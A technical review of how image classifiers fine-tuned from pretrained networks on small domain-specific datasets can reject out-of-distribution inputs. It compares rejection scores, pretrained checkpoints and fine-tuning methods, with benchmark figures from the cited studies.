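# Out-of-distribution rejection for pretrained image classifiers fine-tuned on small domain-specific datasets

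## What it means for an image classifier to reject an input

An image classifier sorts photographs into a fixed list of classes. Out-of-distribution rejection is its ability to withhold a label from a photograph that belongs to none of those classes. Classifiers do not have this ability by default. *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (Techapanurak and Okatani, 2021) describes a smartphone app that identifies dog breeds. If the user points the phone at a sofa, the app may well return "Bull Terrier" with high confidence.

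*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) describes a classifier that sorted photographs of apple leaves into five classes, four diseases and "healthy", with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 93.4%. Shah then ran 8,041 photographs of cars through it. The classifier labeled every car as one of the five leaf conditions, generally with about the same confidence as for real leaves.

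### From photograph to label

Developers seldom train such a classifier from scratch. They start from a pretrained network, whose weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) have already been fitted to a large general collection, usually ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They then fine-tune the network by continuing the training on their own images. Pretraining helps a great deal when the dataset is small. Techapanurak and Okatani used a dataset of 10,222 photographs of 120 dog breeds. Their ResNet-50, a standard network design, reached 26.7% accuracy when they trained it from random weights and 79.4% when they fine-tuned it from ImageNet weights.

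All the layers of the network except the last form the backbone. The backbone turns the pixels of an image into a feature vector z, which in a ResNet-50 is a list of 2,048 numbers. The last layer turns z into one raw number per class, the logit. For class c the logit is ℓ_c = w_c · z + b_c, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. A developer who fine-tunes the network throws away ImageNet's last layer, with its 1,000 logits, and attaches a new one with a logit for each class of the new task. The softmax then converts the C logits into probabilities:

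p_c = exp(ℓ_c) / [exp(ℓ_1) + exp(ℓ_2) + … + exp(ℓ_C)]

The classifier's answer is the class with the largest probability, and that largest probability is the softmax confidence.

Softmax makes the probabilities of the known classes add up to 1 whatever the image, so it leaves no probability for "none of these", and with C classes the confidence can never fall below 1/C. The confidence also depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 8, 3, 3, 3 and 3 give the top class 97.4%, and so do logits of 3, −2, −2, −2 and −2, although every class has less support. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, note that the exponential grows so fast that a small change to the logits can shift the probabilities a lot. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was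 91%.

A classifier's confidence on a meaningless image can be low. *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026) tested its leaf-health classifier on a single image of random noise, and the classifier returned "healthy" with a probability of 53.5%. With two classes, the higher probability is always at least 50%, so the classifier had almost no preference. It still returned a label because it had no way to reject the image.

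### The rejection rule

A rejection rule adds the missing answer. It needs a score S(x), a single number that is higher the more familiar the image x looks, and a threshold τ:

- if S(x) ≥ τ, accept x and return the most probable class;
- if S(x) < τ, reject x.

In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) write the result as one function whose possible outputs are the known classes plus a rejection symbol. The simplest score is the softmax confidence. Others use all the logits, or the distance from the image's feature vector to those of the training images. Distances, like Shah's scores, increase as images get more unusual, so both need a minus sign to fit the rule. Developers commonly set τ using only known images, for instance so that 95% of them are accepted.

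The score can come from outside the classifier. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish a separated rejector, which filters images before the classifier runs, from a dependent rejector, which uses the classifier's output. They also describe integrated models, in which rejection is one more output of the same network. A developer can add a separated rejector to any existing classifier, but it cannot use the classifier's uncertainty, so it is mostly suited to rejecting images unlike anything in the training set.

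Rejection and classification can fail independently. A dog classifier makes a classification error when it mistakes one terrier for another, and a rejection error when it accepts a photo of a sofa, for which none of its labels is correct. Hendrickx and colleagues separate ambiguity rejection, for images in a region where the model cannot tell the known classes apart, from novelty rejection, for images too unlike the training examples. Work on ambiguous cases is also called selective classification, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes from out-of-distribution detection because it deals with uncertainty inside the training distribution. Low softmax confidence can indicate either ambiguity or novelty, but *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of open-set methods, warns that "uncertain is not unknown" and that unknown inputs need not look uncertain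 to the system.

### Unrelated outliers, related outliers and changed conditions

An in-distribution (ID) image is of the kind the classifier was trained on and belongs to a known class. An out-of-distribution (OOD) image, or outlier, belongs to no known class. In the dog-breed app, a sofa is an unrelated outlier, or far-OOD, while a dog of an unlisted breed is a related outlier, or near-OOD. Techapanurak and Okatani built a near-OOD test by training on 20 breeds and holding out five others, including the Shiba Inu and the Yorkshire Terrier.

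*Towards Combined Open Set Recognition and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Fine-grained Classification* separates invalid inputs to a bird classifier from valid birds of unknown species. The distinction matters after rejection because an app can discard a picture of a car, but a rare bird may be just what its users hope to find. The boundary between the two is a matter of degree. With one standard score, the paper's bird classifier separated cars from birds almost perfectly but did much worse on mammals, which have heads and eyes like birds. Inputs that people judge to be closer to the training images are not always harder to reject. Shah expected the leaf classifier to have more trouble rejecting flowers than cars, but found the two about equally hard.

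An image can also belong to a known class but look unfamiliar because conditions have changed. Techapanurak and Okatani give the example of an outdoor surveillance camera whose pictures deteriorate as it ages. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift and covariate shift as independent axes. A semantic shift changes what the image depicts, such as a bicycle the model has never seen before, while a covariate shift changes everything else, as when known objects appear at night. Under a covariate shift, the user normally wants a correct label, not a rejection. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) allows for exceptions such as medical images, where a cautious designer may prefer the model to reject anything that departs from its training data.

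### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC is one of two measures of rejection that recur throughout the literature. It is the chance that a random ID image gets a higher score than a random outlier, with ties counted as half. Suppose three ID images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two outliers score 0.7 and 0.3. The images at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than both outliers, and the image at 0.6 scores higher than only the one at 0.3. The ID image therefore scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83.3%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", a curve that plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of outliers accepted as the threshold moves. The area under this curve equals the chance computed above.

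FPR95 is the percentage of outliers accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate". ID images count as positives, so an accepted outlier is a false positive. With only three ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all three, so the threshold is 0.6. The outlier at 0.7 is accepted and the one at 0.3 is rejected, so FPR95 is 50%. Some papers report TNR95, the percentage of outliers rejected at the same threshold. This report converts those results to FPR95 by subtracting them from 100%.

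Neither measure requires the confidence values to be accurate probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier averaged 91% confidence on noise and still reached an AUROC of 90%, because real digits mostly scored even higher. The measures can also disagree. Gillert and von Lukas compared two ways of rejecting insects with a bird classifier. The first had an AUROC of 83.6% and an FPR95 of 64%. The second had a worse AUROC, 77.6%, but a better FPR95, 51%, because it separated some insects very cleanly and mistook others for birds. FPR95 describes performance at a single threshold and is sensitive to small changes in it, while AUROC averages over all thresholds, including impractical ones.

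For Shah's leaf classifier and the cars, softmax confidence gave an AUROC of 48.2% and an FPR95 of 100%, meaning that a threshold that accepted 95% of the leaves also accepted all the cars. Shah's baseline figures need some care because the softmax AUROC for flower photographs is 41.5% in the results table but 58% in a later analysis of the same baseline. The two values add up to almost 100%, as they would if the sign of the score were reversed in one of them. With either sign, the AUROC for cars is within two points of the 50% expected from guessing.

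### Why small specialised sets are different

The dog-breed set has about 85 photographs per breed, including any set aside for testing. Rare classes have fewer, and Gillert and von Lukas point out that only a few pictures exist for most bird species. This scarcity limits what a developer can estimate. A score that measures how the features of known images spread in every direction needs a covariance matrix, which has about 2.1 million distinct entries for 2,048 features. A few thousand images are not enough to estimate those entries reliably without strong simplifying assumptions.

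Specialised tasks also often have few classes, and their images look alike. Every picture in an apple-leaf dataset shows a leaf, so the features that identify it as a leaf don't help tell scab from rust, and training need not preserve them. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barney, the purple cartoon character, whom a model could classify as a dinosaur because it never needed colour to tell its training dinosaurs apart. The paper proves that a network loses all the information that identifies the domain if it compresses its input as far as the task allows. Real networks need not compress that far, and the paper's measurements show a partial loss. Across its narrow datasets, a fine-tuned ResNet-50 had an average FPR95 of 38.9% on unrelated images, compared with 0.9% for distances between pretrained features without fine-tuning.

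*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, describes the loss geometrically. Telling C classes apart takes at most C − 1 directions in feature space, or four for a five-class leaf dataset, and training compresses nearly all the variation into those directions. If a car's features happen to fall near a leaf's along those directions, a score computed from them contains little information to tell them apart. The compression was severe in six of the eight datasets but mild for rocks and household waste, where images within a class differ a lot from one another.

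The backbone has already learned to distinguish many things outside the task. ImageNet contains cars and, by Techapanurak and Okatani's count, 118 breeds of dog. This helps with unrelated outliers, as the 0.9% suggests, but not with related ones. On new classes from the same subject, the same untouched features had an FPR95 of 79.7%, against 61.8% for the fine-tuned network. It also complicates testing, since the backbone may have already learned a breed that is new to the classifier. Gillert and von Lukas held out only dog breeds and birds that ImageNet lacks. Techapanurak and Okatani deliberately kept the overlap because it could occur in practice.

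Fine-tuned classifiers can still reject unfamiliar inputs well. Techapanurak and Okatani fine-tuned networks on dogs, plant seedlings, food, birds and cars, tested each network on the other four subjects, and found that rejection was close to perfect with nearly every score they tried. Shah used a broadly similar method, fine-tuning an ImageNet network on one narrow subject, but rejection was no better than guessing.

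### From reject options to the softmax baseline

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea of letting a classifier decline to answer to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow, whose later *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) worked out how errors fall as rejections rise. Suppose a wrong label incurs a loss of 1 and a rejection incurs a loss of λ. If the most likely class has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so Chow's rule is to reject whenever p is below 1 − λ. With λ at 0.2, the classifier should decline when p is below 0.8. The rule is optimal when the probabilities are right. Dalitz notes in *kNN Confidence and Rejection* that Chow assumed all classes and probabilities were known beforehand, an assumption that fails when a dog-breed classifier receives a photo of a sofa. By 1993 other researchers were proposing "distance rejection" for examples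 far from the training data.

In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues formally defined the problem of unknown classes. They started from classifiers that divide feature space in two with a plane. Such a classifier labels everything on one side "dog", however far it lies from any dog in the training set, so it can easily label a raccoon "dog" too. They defined open space risk as the fraction of the positively labelled space that lies far from known examples. Under their definition, a classifier should keep this fraction small while still fitting the training data. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2016), Bendale and Boult extended this work to deep networks with OpenMax, a replacement for the softmax that measures how far an image's logits lie from the average for each class and assigns some probability to "unknown". They considered a plain threshold on softmax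 confidence weak because only a small fraction of unknown images produce uncertain predictions.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) were more hopeful about that plain threshold. They argued that confidence on an outlier may be high but tends to be lower than on a correctly classified image, and that this difference is enough for rejection. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten everyday classes, reached an AUROC of 95% in separating CIFAR-10 images from pictures of scenes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their score as a baseline that remains hard to beat. According to Techapanurak and Okatani, most later studies copied Hendrycks and Gimpel's procedure, often including the datasets. The CIFAR-10 network was trained from random weights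 on 50,000 images, 5,000 per class, so the softmax baseline's early results offer little evidence about a pretrained network fine-tuned on 85 photographs per breed.

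## Choosing the pretrained network

Dozens of ResNet-50 checkpoints, or saved sets of weights, pretrained on ImageNet are available. They share one design but were trained differently, some with ImageNet's labels and some without. For a classifier that must also reject outliers, the choice depends more on how the developer will fine-tune the network and which rejection score they will use than on ImageNet accuracy, which developers usually use to compare checkpoints.

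### Training from scratch compared with fine-tuning

Early evidence on whether pretraining helps rejection was mixed. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) compared the softmax confidence of networks with and without pretraining. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, pretraining raised the AUROC on texture images from 88.3% to 93.7%. With Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the mean AUROC over eight kinds of outlier rose only from 71.8% to 73.9%, and that gain came from Gaussian noise. The mean over the other seven kinds was 75.0% without pretraining and 74.8% with it, and pretraining made rejection worse on four of them.

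Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both have hundreds or thousands of images per class. Techapanurak and Okatani used their five image sets to test whether the benefit would hold for other subjects and dataset sizes. For each set, the other four served as outliers. They trained one ResNet-50 on each set from random weights and fine-tuned another from ImageNet weights, and they repeated each training three times. They fine-tuned with a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the initial rate for training from scratch, so each step changed the pretrained weights only slightly.

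| ID set | Classes | Images | Accuracy from scratch | Accuracy fine-tuned | Softmax AUROC from scratch | Softmax AUROC fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 120 | 10,222 | 26.7% | 79.4% | 71.8% | 99.7% |
| Plant seedlings | 12 | 5,544 | 94.1% | 95.2% | 77.1% | 96.2% |
| Food | 101 | 101,000 | 75.5% | 80.5% | 83.5% | 83.2% |
| Birds | 200 | 11,788 | 24.7% | 71.9% | 49.8% | 98.1% |
| Cars | 196 | 16,185 | 18.2% | 77.6% | 62.4% | 95.4% |

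The AUROC columns give the average over the four outlier sets. The bird classifier improved the most. Its AUROC ranged from 33% to 59% across the outlier sets when it was trained from scratch, and from 96% to 100% when it was fine-tuned from ImageNet weights. The 33% was for seedlings, and a value that far below 50% means the network was usually more confident about a seedling than about a bird.

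Part of the gain probably comes from better classification. A network that identifies only a quarter of birds correctly is likely to assign them low confidence, which outliers can easily match. But better classification doesn't explain the whole gain. Pretraining raised the seedling classifier's average AUROC by 19 points but its accuracy by only about one point, because 5,544 images are plenty for 12 classes. The pretrained features evidently also helped it separate seedlings from dogs and cars.

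Techapanurak and Okatani write that fine-tuning improved rejection for every dataset and method, but their own figures show no average gain for softmax confidence on food. Pretraining added two or three points of AUROC when the outliers were dogs, birds or cars, but a fall from 63.6% to 54.3% on seedlings offset those gains. The three runs varied so much that the fall could be chance. Mahalanobis distance, computed on the same fine-tuned networks, separated seedlings from food with an AUROC of 97.5%, so the networks' layers still held information that distinguished the two, even though softmax confidence did not reflect it.

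The benefit for related outliers was also uneven. When Techapanurak and Okatani tested on held-out dog breeds, fine-tuning raised the softmax AUROC from 61.1% to 88.7%. In a similar test with food, they removed eight dishes that ImageNet contains, trained on 46 others and tested on another 47, and the AUROC rose only from 82.5% to 84.6%. Pretraining may have added less for food because the classifier had 800 training photographs per dish, while the dog set has about 200 photographs per breed in total. But the dog breeds, unlike the dishes, also overlap with ImageNet's classes, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

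### Outliers that resemble the pretraining data

A car is an outlier for a leaf classifier, even though the backbone learned to recognise cars from ImageNet. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-Trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, use the term PT-OOD ("pre-trained OOD") for such outliers, which resemble the pretraining data in both appearance and subject. They found that how a network was pretrained on ImageNet strongly affects whether the finished classifier rejects them.

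Miyai and colleagues mainly compared supervised and self-supervised pretraining. In supervised pretraining, the network learns to predict ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Self-supervised methods, such as MoCo v2, SwAV and BYOL, use no labels. A typical one crops and recolours the same photograph in two ways and trains the network to compute similar features for both versions. Miyai and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained in each way, froze the backbone and trained only a new final layer on the ID set, which is called linear probing. Their PT-OOD images were held-out images from 30 ImageNet classes, chosen to avoid testing on the pretraining photographs themselves. They compared these with iSUN, a set of low-resolution pictures of scenes that look unlike ImageNet's photographs.

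With Food-101 as the ID set, the results were:

| Pretraining | Accuracy on food | Softmax AUROC, iSUN outliers | Softmax AUROC, ImageNet-like outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 69.7% | 97.9% | 93.6% |
| BYOL | 73.7% | 95.1% | 87.0% |
| SwAV | 73.0% | 90.8% | 83.1% |
| MoCo v2 | 68.3% | 90.2% | 68.7% |

MoCo v2 was only slightly less accurate than the supervised network at classifying dishes, but its AUROC was 25 points lower on ImageNet-like outliers and 8 points lower on iSUN. BYOL was four points more accurate than the supervised network but worse at rejecting outliers, so a developer who compared these backbones by accuracy alone would have picked BYOL.

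Miyai and colleagues explain the difference by linear separability, how easily a flat boundary can divide one group of feature vectors from the rest. Supervised pretraining pushes all images of a class towards the same point in feature space. Photographs of toasters, for example, form a tight cluster, and a food classifier's final layer is unlikely to give confident predictions for the whole cluster. Self-supervised pretraining does not force images of a class together, so the toaster photographs spread out through feature space, and some land where the final layer confidently predicts a dish.

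This account fits the results, but the evidence for it is indirect. The paper's picture of clustered and scattered outliers is a schematic drawing, because the usual ways of plotting features do not show decision boundaries. Two experiments checked for other causes. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, replacing softmax confidence with the energy score still left a large gap, with the supervised network at 98.9% and MoCo v2 at 62.2%. Using a final stage of three layers instead of one did not close the gap either. The cause therefore seems to be the backbone's features rather than one weak score.

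CLIP had the same weakness. The network learned to match 400 million web images with their captions, so almost any ordinary photograph resembles something in its pretraining data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 everyday classes, a linear probe on CLIP was slightly more accurate than one on a supervised network of the same design (82.4% against 80.3%), but its softmax AUROC on ImageNet-like outliers was 68.0%, compared with 93.4% for the supervised network.

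Miyai and colleagues propose leaving the final layer out of the rejection decision. They compute a new image's feature vector with the unmodified backbone, measure its distance to the nearest feature vectors of the ID training images, and treat the image as an outlier if it has no close neighbours. On Food-101, this raised the AUROC for MoCo v2 from 68.7% to 99.8%, and the other three backbones reached 99.9%. The MoCo v2 features already distinguished food from other objects, but the confidence of the new final layer did not reflect this. On Caltech-101, a set of everyday objects with roughly 40 to 800 images per class, the gain was smaller, from 85.4% to 96.4% for MoCo v2 and from 97.5% to 97.9% for the supervised network.

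Some of the paper's highest scores need more caution. With CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the ID set, nearest-neighbour distance reached 100% or very close to it for every backbone, but blur alone could have separated the ID images from the outliers. The CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide and were enlarged to 224, while the ImageNet photographs were sharp. When both sets were blurry, with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, nearest-neighbour distance did worse than softmax confidence (81.6% against 88.3% for the supervised network). The paper suggests that the backbone lacks information about such images. Another possible explanation is the weakness that untouched ImageNet features showed on related outliers. *Beyond the Class Subspace* also found this weakness on its eight specialised image sets with DINOv2, a self-supervised network pretrained on a much larger collection than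 ImageNet. Mahalanobis distance in DINOv2's untouched features had an AUROC of 99.6% on unrelated outliers but only 62.3% on held-out classes from the same subject.

All of these comparisons between supervised and self-supervised networks used frozen backbones. When Miyai and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on CIFAR-10, the softmax AUROC rose from 69.4% to 93.0% for MoCo v2 and from 95.8% to 97.1% for the supervised network, which narrowed the gap from 26 points to 4. They argue that full fine-tuning makes the backbone forget much of what it learned about ImageNet's objects, so the pretraining method matters less.

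Results on specialised sets are similar. Yang and colleagues fully fine-tuned both a supervised ImageNet ResNet-50 and DINOv2 on their eight sets, three of which had fewer than 5,000 training images. On unrelated outliers, Mahalanobis distance gave an average AUROC of 91.2% for the ResNet-50 and 91.4% for DINOv2. With softmax confidence, the supervised network still did better, at 81.0% to 76.5%. The two networks also differ in design and pretraining data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of labels. CIFAR-10 is also far larger than a typical specialised set. Fine-tuning on a few hundred images may change a backbone less and so preserve more of the original difference between networks, but neither group tested this directly.

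### Accuracy and the ImageNet training recipe

Supervised checkpoints also differ in their training recipes, which specify the image augmentation, the loss function and the length of training. Newer recipes have raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 from about 76% to 81% without changing its architecture.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared the ImageNet accuracy of 54 models with the AUROC of their softmax confidence and found that more accurate models were generally better at rejection. Above about 75% accuracy, however, the results varied much more, and the pretraining data had a larger influence. Some of the best models had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that included the test outliers. Because the models differed in both design and data, the effect of the training recipe is hard to isolate.

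*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) removed those complications by comparing 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet that differed only in training strategy. It treated ImageNet as the ID set and applied 21 rejection scores to eight outlier sets, ranging from photographs of objects close to ImageNet's classes to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

Rejection improved with accuracy up to the level of the original recipe, 76.2%, and then declined slightly. Spearman's rank correlation between the two was 0.38 for networks below that accuracy and −0.08 for networks above it, where 1 means the rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Most of the low-accuracy networks had gone through adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. The improvement therefore comes largely from one unusual family of networks, and is little help to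 a developer choosing between ordinary checkpoints.

A correlation of −0.08 is very weak, but it conceals large differences between individual checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (adversarial series, with the alterations set to zero) | 75.9% | 88.9% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| timm A1 | 80.1% | 84.7% |
| timm A1h | 80.2% | 75.7% |
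| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 74.3% |

The AUROC is an average over all 21 scores and eight outlier sets. The timm checkpoints are from a widely used collection of pretrained models. A1 and A1h differ by only 0.01 points in accuracy but by nine points in AUROC. TorchVision 2 was the most accurate of the 56 networks and had one of the lowest AUROCs. But AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered versions of a photograph, improved accuracy slightly without harming rejection.

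Krumpl and colleagues attribute much of the damage to strong regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training images too closely. MixUp, for example, blends two photographs and trains the network to predict a matching blend of their labels, while CutMix pastes part of one photograph into another. With these methods and with TorchVision 2, the features became more compressed and the largest logit varied less from image to image, so ID images and outliers overlapped more. Scores based on the network's outputs degraded most, while those based on distances or feature statistics were more stable.

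How well a checkpoint supports rejection therefore depends on the score used with it. In the study's breakdown of the variation in AUROC, the kind of outlier accounted for 34%, the particular combination of network and score for 21%, the network alone for 10%, and the score alone for 7%. Several scores that performed very well on the original ResNet-50 recipe lost much of their advantage on other checkpoints, probably because they were developed on that recipe.

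None of these 56 networks was trained further on a small specialised task, so we can only infer that a checkpoint that rejects poorly on ImageNet will also make a poor starting point for a leaf classifier. The inference is more plausible for linear probing, which leaves the compressed features unchanged. Full fine-tuning changes the features as well as replacing the final layer, so it may or may not fix the problem.

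Some evidence also goes against the inference. The supervised ResNet-50 that Miyai and colleagues used was a timm checkpoint trained with a modern recipe that included MixUp and CutMix. With a linear probe on food, it had a softmax AUROC of 93.6% on ImageNet-like outliers, the best of their four ResNet-50s. A modern recipe therefore does not rule out good rejection after transfer, though the original recipe, which they did not test, might have done better still.

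### Larger pretraining sets and larger networks

More pretraining data modestly improves rejection. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tests ImageNet classifiers on difficult outliers found inside ImageNet's own validation set and reports each classifier's best FPR95 across 21 scores. The average was 79.0% for models trained only on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes and 73.7% for those first pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K. For some CLIP networks, an intermediate round of training on about 12,000 ImageNet classes lowered FPR95 by 3.4 points while changing accuracy by less than one point.

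The best result in that study came from a linear probe on a DINOv3 network with about seven billion parameters, some 250 times as many as a ResNet-50, and it still accepted 64.4% of the outliers. DINOv3 is self-supervised, like MoCo v2, which had poor results, but this result used a variant of Mahalanobis distance instead of softmax confidence. A strong self-supervised backbone can therefore be a good basis for rejection when the score uses its features directly.

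Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, found that frozen features support rejection even without class labels for the ID images. They compared a score based on an image's immediate neighbourhood in feature space with one that models the ID features as a whole. Both improved with better backbones, and the difference between them disappeared as the backbones grew. The choice of feature-based score may therefore matter less to a developer who can run a large frozen network.

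### Picking a checkpoint

For a developer who plans to fine-tune all the weights and reject by softmax confidence, a supervised ImageNet checkpoint from the original training recipe is a sensible default because it matches the conditions under which many rejection scores were developed. The newer weights may produce a more accurate specialised classifier, but how much they impair rejection after fine-tuning is unknown. Fine-tuning on a small image set takes little enough compute that the developer can try both and compare them on a few hundred outliers.

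Those outliers should include both everyday objects that ImageNet covers, such as cars and furniture, and images unlike anything in it. In a test on low-resolution scenes alone, MoCo v2 would have looked acceptable for the food classifier, with an AUROC of 90%, even though it has trouble rejecting ordinary objects.

The choice of score matters more if the backbone stays frozen. Softmax confidence is risky with a self-supervised or CLIP backbone, even when the classifier is accurate. Such a backbone is a better choice when the developer plans to reject inputs by distance in its features and mainly expects unrelated outliers. If new breeds or species are the main concern, DINOv2's 62.3% on held-out classes is a reason not to rely on frozen features alone.

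## Fine-tuning on a small image set

After choosing a checkpoint, a developer decides how many of its weights to train. Training more of them fits the features more closely to the known classes, which can help a dog-breed classifier detect an unlisted breed. It can also erase features the task doesn't need, such as those that distinguish a car from a leaf. With only a few images per class, the network may memorise them instead of learning what the images in each class have in common.

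### Linear probing

Every procedure begins by replacing the pretrained model's final layer with a randomly initialized one. Linear probing trains only this new layer. For a ResNet-50 classifying five leaf conditions, the layer has 10,245 parameters (5 × 2,048 weights and 5 biases), compared with more than 20 million in the backbone. Because the backbone doesn't change, the developer can compute and store each image's feature vector once, then fit the final layer by logistic regression.

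Linear probing doesn't change the pretrained features, so a rejection score based on distances between them is the same with or without the new layer. Only scores based on the logits depend on how well that layer was trained. Linear probing also leaves the classes as spread out as they were after pretraining. If two dog breeds overlap in feature space, no final layer can fully separate them, and an unlisted breed may well fall in the same region.

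### Full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning trains the backbone along with the new layer. For a training image of class y, the usual loss is L = −log p_y, and its gradient with respect to the feature vector z is

∂L/∂z = (p_1 w_1 + p_2 w_2 + … + p_C w_C) − w_y

where w_c is the final layer's weight vector for class c. Training moves against the gradient. It therefore pushes z towards the weight vector of the correct class and away from the average of all the weight vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. Over many images, this gathers each class into a cluster and drives the clusters apart. The loss gives the network no reason to keep information that doesn't help with this.

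Tighter clusters can make related outliers easier to spot. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) plotted a vision transformer's features for two CIFAR-100 classes, sunflowers and turtles, and for automobiles from CIFAR-10 as outliers. The pretrained transformer already separated sunflowers from turtles, but the automobiles did not have clearly larger Mahalanobis distances than the known classes until after full fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. Longer training also helped. A transformer stopped early, at 88.7% accuracy, had an AUROC of 93.1% for detecting CIFAR-10 images as outliers, and one trained to about 91% accuracy had 95.5%.

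Developers limit these changes with a small learning rate. In *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024) used a rate of 0.0001, or 0.00001 for very large image sets. They made 25 passes through the training images and raised the rate gradually over the first five.

A random final layer undermines this caution because, in the formula above, its weight vectors push the features in directions unrelated to the classes. The push is strongest at the start, when the predictions are worst. The remedy is to train only the final layer first (linear probing), then unfreeze the backbone and continue with a small learning rate. By then p_y is high for most training images, so the gradient is small and its direction is related to the classes. The features should change less and keep more of their general content. This should help the classifier reject unrelated outliers,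 but none of the rejection benchmarks discussed below tested this effect.

### Adapters, prompts and low-rank updates

Parameter-efficient methods freeze the pretrained weights, or nearly all of them, and train a small addition. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, write the general form as W₀x + ΔWx, where W₀ holds the frozen weights and ΔW the trainable change. The methods differ in how they restrict ΔW and where they put it:

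- An adapter is a small network inserted into each layer of a transformer. It compresses the features, expands them again and adds the result to what it received.
- Visual prompts are extra vectors that enter a layer alongside the vectors for the image patches. Training adjusts only these extra vectors and the final layer.
- LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, writes ΔW as the product of two thin matrices. A 768 × 768 weight matrix has 589,824 entries. At rank 8, the two thin matrices have 12,288 entries between them, about 2% as many.
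- BitFit trains only the constants that each layer adds to its outputs.

An adapter or a prompt changes the input to every later layer, so the features change even when the pretrained weights W₀ are frozen. Freezing W₀ does limit how much they can change, and it lets the developer recover the original features exactly by turning off the adapter or prompt. With full fine-tuning, recovering them requires a second copy of the network.

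CLIP allows another variant because it compares images with captions. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (2023) covers methods that leave both the image and text networks frozen. One method learns a few vectors that replace ordinary words in each class's caption.

### Results with two to sixteen images per class

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared how full fine-tuning, linear probing, adapters and visual prompts (ten prompt vectors in each layer) affect rejection when images are scarce, in *Towards Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They started from vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K and trained them on 2, 4, 8 or 16 images per class, or on the full training sets. For each network they computed six rejection scores, five from the logits and one from the distance to the nearest training features.

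Their ID sets were ImageNet, Food-101, Oxford Pets and CIFAR-100. For the first three, the outliers came from collections of scenes, textures, and plants and animals. For CIFAR-100, they came from Tiny ImageNet, which is a harder test because both sets show everyday objects. The results for Food-101, with softmax confidence as the score, were:

| Method | Accuracy, 2 per class | Accuracy, 16 per class | Accuracy, all images | AUROC, 2 per class | AUROC, 16 per class | AUROC, all images |
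|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 27.1% | 68.0% | 89.2% | 87.3% | 97.4% | 97.2% |
| Linear probing | 47.9% | 68.2% | 80.4% | 96.6% | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| Adapters | 49.0% | 75.2% | 87.6% | 97.6% | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| Visual prompts | 50.5% | 77.3% | 87.9% | 96.6% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

With two images per dish, full fine-tuning was worst at both classification and rejection by a wide margin. With 16 images per dish, most of the difference in rejection had disappeared. With all the images, full fine-tuning was the most accurate method but still had the lowest AUROC.

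Dong and colleagues' tables support their claim that linear probing falls clearly behind the other methods once the full training set is available, but only for accuracy and not for rejection. On ImageNet with all the images, for example, the energy score, which uses all the logits, had an AUROC of 91.7% with linear probing and 91.1% with full fine-tuning.

On the harder CIFAR-100 test, the choice of method mattered more. With two images per class and the energy score, the AUROC was 61.6% for full fine-tuning, 64.6% for linear probing, 72.5% for adapters and 77.5% for prompts. With all the images, prompts had the lowest AUROC, at 80.4%, while the other three methods reached between 82.5% and 84.9%. Linear probing had a respectable AUROC in this setting but an accuracy of only 61.1%, against 84.5% for full fine-tuning.

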